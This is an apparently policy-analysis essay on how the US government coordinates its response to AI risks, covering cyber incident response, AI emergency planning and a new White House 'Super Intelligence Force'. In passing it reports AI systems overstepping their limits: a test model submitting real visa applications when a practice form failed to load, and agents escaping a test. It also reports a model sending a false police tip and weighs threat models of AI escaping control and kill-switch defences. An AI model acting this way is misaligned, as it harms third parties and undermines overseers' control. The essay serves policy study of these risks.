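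A coordinator in the White House is closer to the president but may lack staff and authority. In October 2001 President Bush appointed Tom Ridge to coordinate homeland security from the White House. Ridge didn't control the departments' budgets, and departments resisted his plan to merge the border agencies. About a year later Congress created a full department for homeland security. A coordinator can also stop other agencies from speaking, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials did when they told CAISI to stop publishing.

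Alexander George proposed a different role for the White House in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Under multiple advocacy, officials with different views argue in front of the president, and a neutral manager makes sure that the contest is fair. George set three conditions:

- No side has far more information, staff or influence than the others.
- The president, or someone close to the president, takes part and supervises.
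- There is enough time to argue.

The June order against Anthropic failed at least the last condition, since officials decided within about a day. The encryption discoveries were a better opportunity, because private talks had been going on since the summer. But the first condition would still have been hard to meet, because only the NSA had enough experts to judge the mathematics. Someone would have needed to give the other agencies access to independent cryptographers.

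Recorded dissents are cheaper and take less time. A joint report on a model could give each agency's estimate of the danger, its confidence and its main reason, without forcing a compromise that nobody believes. The dissents help only if the reader cares about the disagreement, and Bush's advisers apparently did not in 2002. Recording them also lets later readers learn which agency tends to be right. After 50 or so model reviews, that record might be more useful than any individual dissent.

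Agreed triggers settle in advance what evidence will lead to what response. They suit governments that mostly run on routines, because they create a routine before anyone needs it. But a badly chosen trigger can cause trouble. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared swine flu a pandemic under a definition based on how widely the virus had spread, regardless of its severity. Some European governments had contracts to buy vaccine that took effect with the declaration, and they ended up with millions of unused doses. An AI trigger based only on a model's hacking score could fail similarly, because the score doesn't measure how many people can use the model or how well defenders can respond.

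### Joint groups for major cyber incidents

American officials already have a procedure for dividing the response to serious cyberattacks among several agencies without a single lead. President Obama created it in a 2016 directive, and CISA (2024) described it in a draft of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The FBI pursues the attacker ("threat response"), CISA helps victims repair their systems ("asset response"), and ODNI coordinates intelligence. The victim handles its own part of the response. For a major incident, these agencies form a temporary Unified Coordination Group.

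In December 2020, after the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, the FBI, CISA and ODNI formed a group to coordinate the response, with support from the NSA. The group shared evidence and, in January, issued a joint assessment that the hackers were probably Russian. But a procedure for responding does little to help with detection, and the attack had gone on for months before FireEye noticed it.

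The division also assumes an attacker, so it fits badly when a company loses control of its own agents, as OpenAI did in July. An AI version would probably need a fifth job, in which CAISSI or another technical body preserves the developer's records and tests whether the model would repeat the behavior.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May presentation from NIST and CAISI, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. That is quicker than building a separate system, and it uses people who already know one another. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise, found that "established relationships are key to effective coordination". Many of those relationships have probably been lost after CISA's staff losses and the changes of director at the AI testing centre.

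### Plans for AI emergencies

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined the government's readiness for three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Parts of these scenarios now look quite accurate. In 2026 officials dealt with AI agents that escaped a test, a safeguard bypass (for hacking, not biology), and a fear that China would steal discoveries about encryption. Different officials handled each one, using different procedures.

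RAND has studied the first scenario in more detail. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the problem into detection, escalation, and containment. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines drastic measures against an AI that has already spread around the world, such as shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and finds serious problems with them. If the last resorts are that flawed, governments have to rely mostly on noticing an escape early, while one company can still stop it by switching off its own computers.

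In December 2026, Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, proposed a system with three parts:

- early warning, with mandatory incident reports and rewards for whistleblowers
- legal power and technical means to shut down data centres and disable advanced chips
- a way to cut off dangerous AI operations abroad from American networks

Under the plan, Congress would define in advance what triggers a shutdown, because a threat might develop within hours. An independent body would authorize the shutdown quickly, courts and Congress would review it afterwards, and the power would expire automatically.

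These limits partly address the worry that presidents might abuse the power, but a remote switch that disables chips would also be an obvious target for hackers, and closing a data centre does nothing about copies of a model elsewhere. Wasinger and Yang want an "independently verified, imminent existential threat" before anyone uses the switch, but verification by several agencies resembles the all-three rule, which catches few dangers. Early warning has the fewest of these drawbacks and would also help with smaller incidents.

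### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The Associated Press reported that its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the public. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

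The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Semafor). The task force's leaders also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

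Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Cairncross run a group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, while Michael is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Attendees at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The Force's first case came from Anthropic. One of its test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) reported in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate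 "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

Prompt notification solves only part of the problem. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. Better monitoring could have saved two months, compared with the days a notification rule would have saved.

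*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), a second Semafor article, reported that early reactions to Clayton were mostly positive and that the Force was concentrating on existing law. The Force's record on coordination is mixed. Clayton issued a statement alongside the companies' on 5 December, but the Force, then two months old, had not prevented the confusing notices three days earlier. No public account shows whether its leaders saw those notices beforehand.

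### Risks an intelligence-led body may miss

VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden work on AI safety had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. An intelligence chief is well placed to learn about foreign models, the theft of American models, and hacking. If Chinese researchers make the same discoveries about encryption, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence will probably know before the Commerce Department does.

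The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is likely to be weakest on dangers with no foreign adversary, such as AI agents misbehaving inside an American company or an amateur getting help with dangerous chemistry. Intelligence agencies mainly watch foreigners, and American law limits what they can collect about people in the United States. ODNI may also have lost expertise in some subjects. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced large staff cuts, including to its centres for cyber threats and biosecurity.

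The Force's first two months only partly support this prediction. Its first case was a domestic failure with no adversary, and one of its three areas of risk is control of models. Ferguson's place on it also means that consumer protection is represented. However, the public response to the visa applications focused more on how quickly companies report and correct such incidents than on why the model behaved that way. None of the four leaders comes from CAISSI, whose staff study that question. The prediction will look stronger if the science advisers' report treats model control mainly as keeping hackers out.

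Clayton's background also complicates the prediction. ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* records that he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety standards. American stockbrokers already have one, under the SEC's supervision. The idea fits Clayton's old job better than his current one, which supports Jost and colleagues' finding that an adviser's personal outlook matters. But the SEC can overrule the stockbrokers' organization, and no American agency yet has similar authority over AI companies.

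Clayton's role in domestic policy is unusual for an intelligence chief. He would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies, unions and consumer groups may find it harder to challenge a decision if the evidence behind it is classified.

The reporting system could also have a conflict of interest, because companies would be confiding in officials whose agencies can punish them. Hoefer noted that a candid report, which shows what a company's engineers knew and when, is as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Michael, who is designing the system, works for the department that declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ferguson's agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

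In the 1970s, American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NIST could collect AI reports in the same way, since it has no power to punish anyone. Serious incidents would still need to go straight to agencies that can act, so the scheme would work best for near misses.
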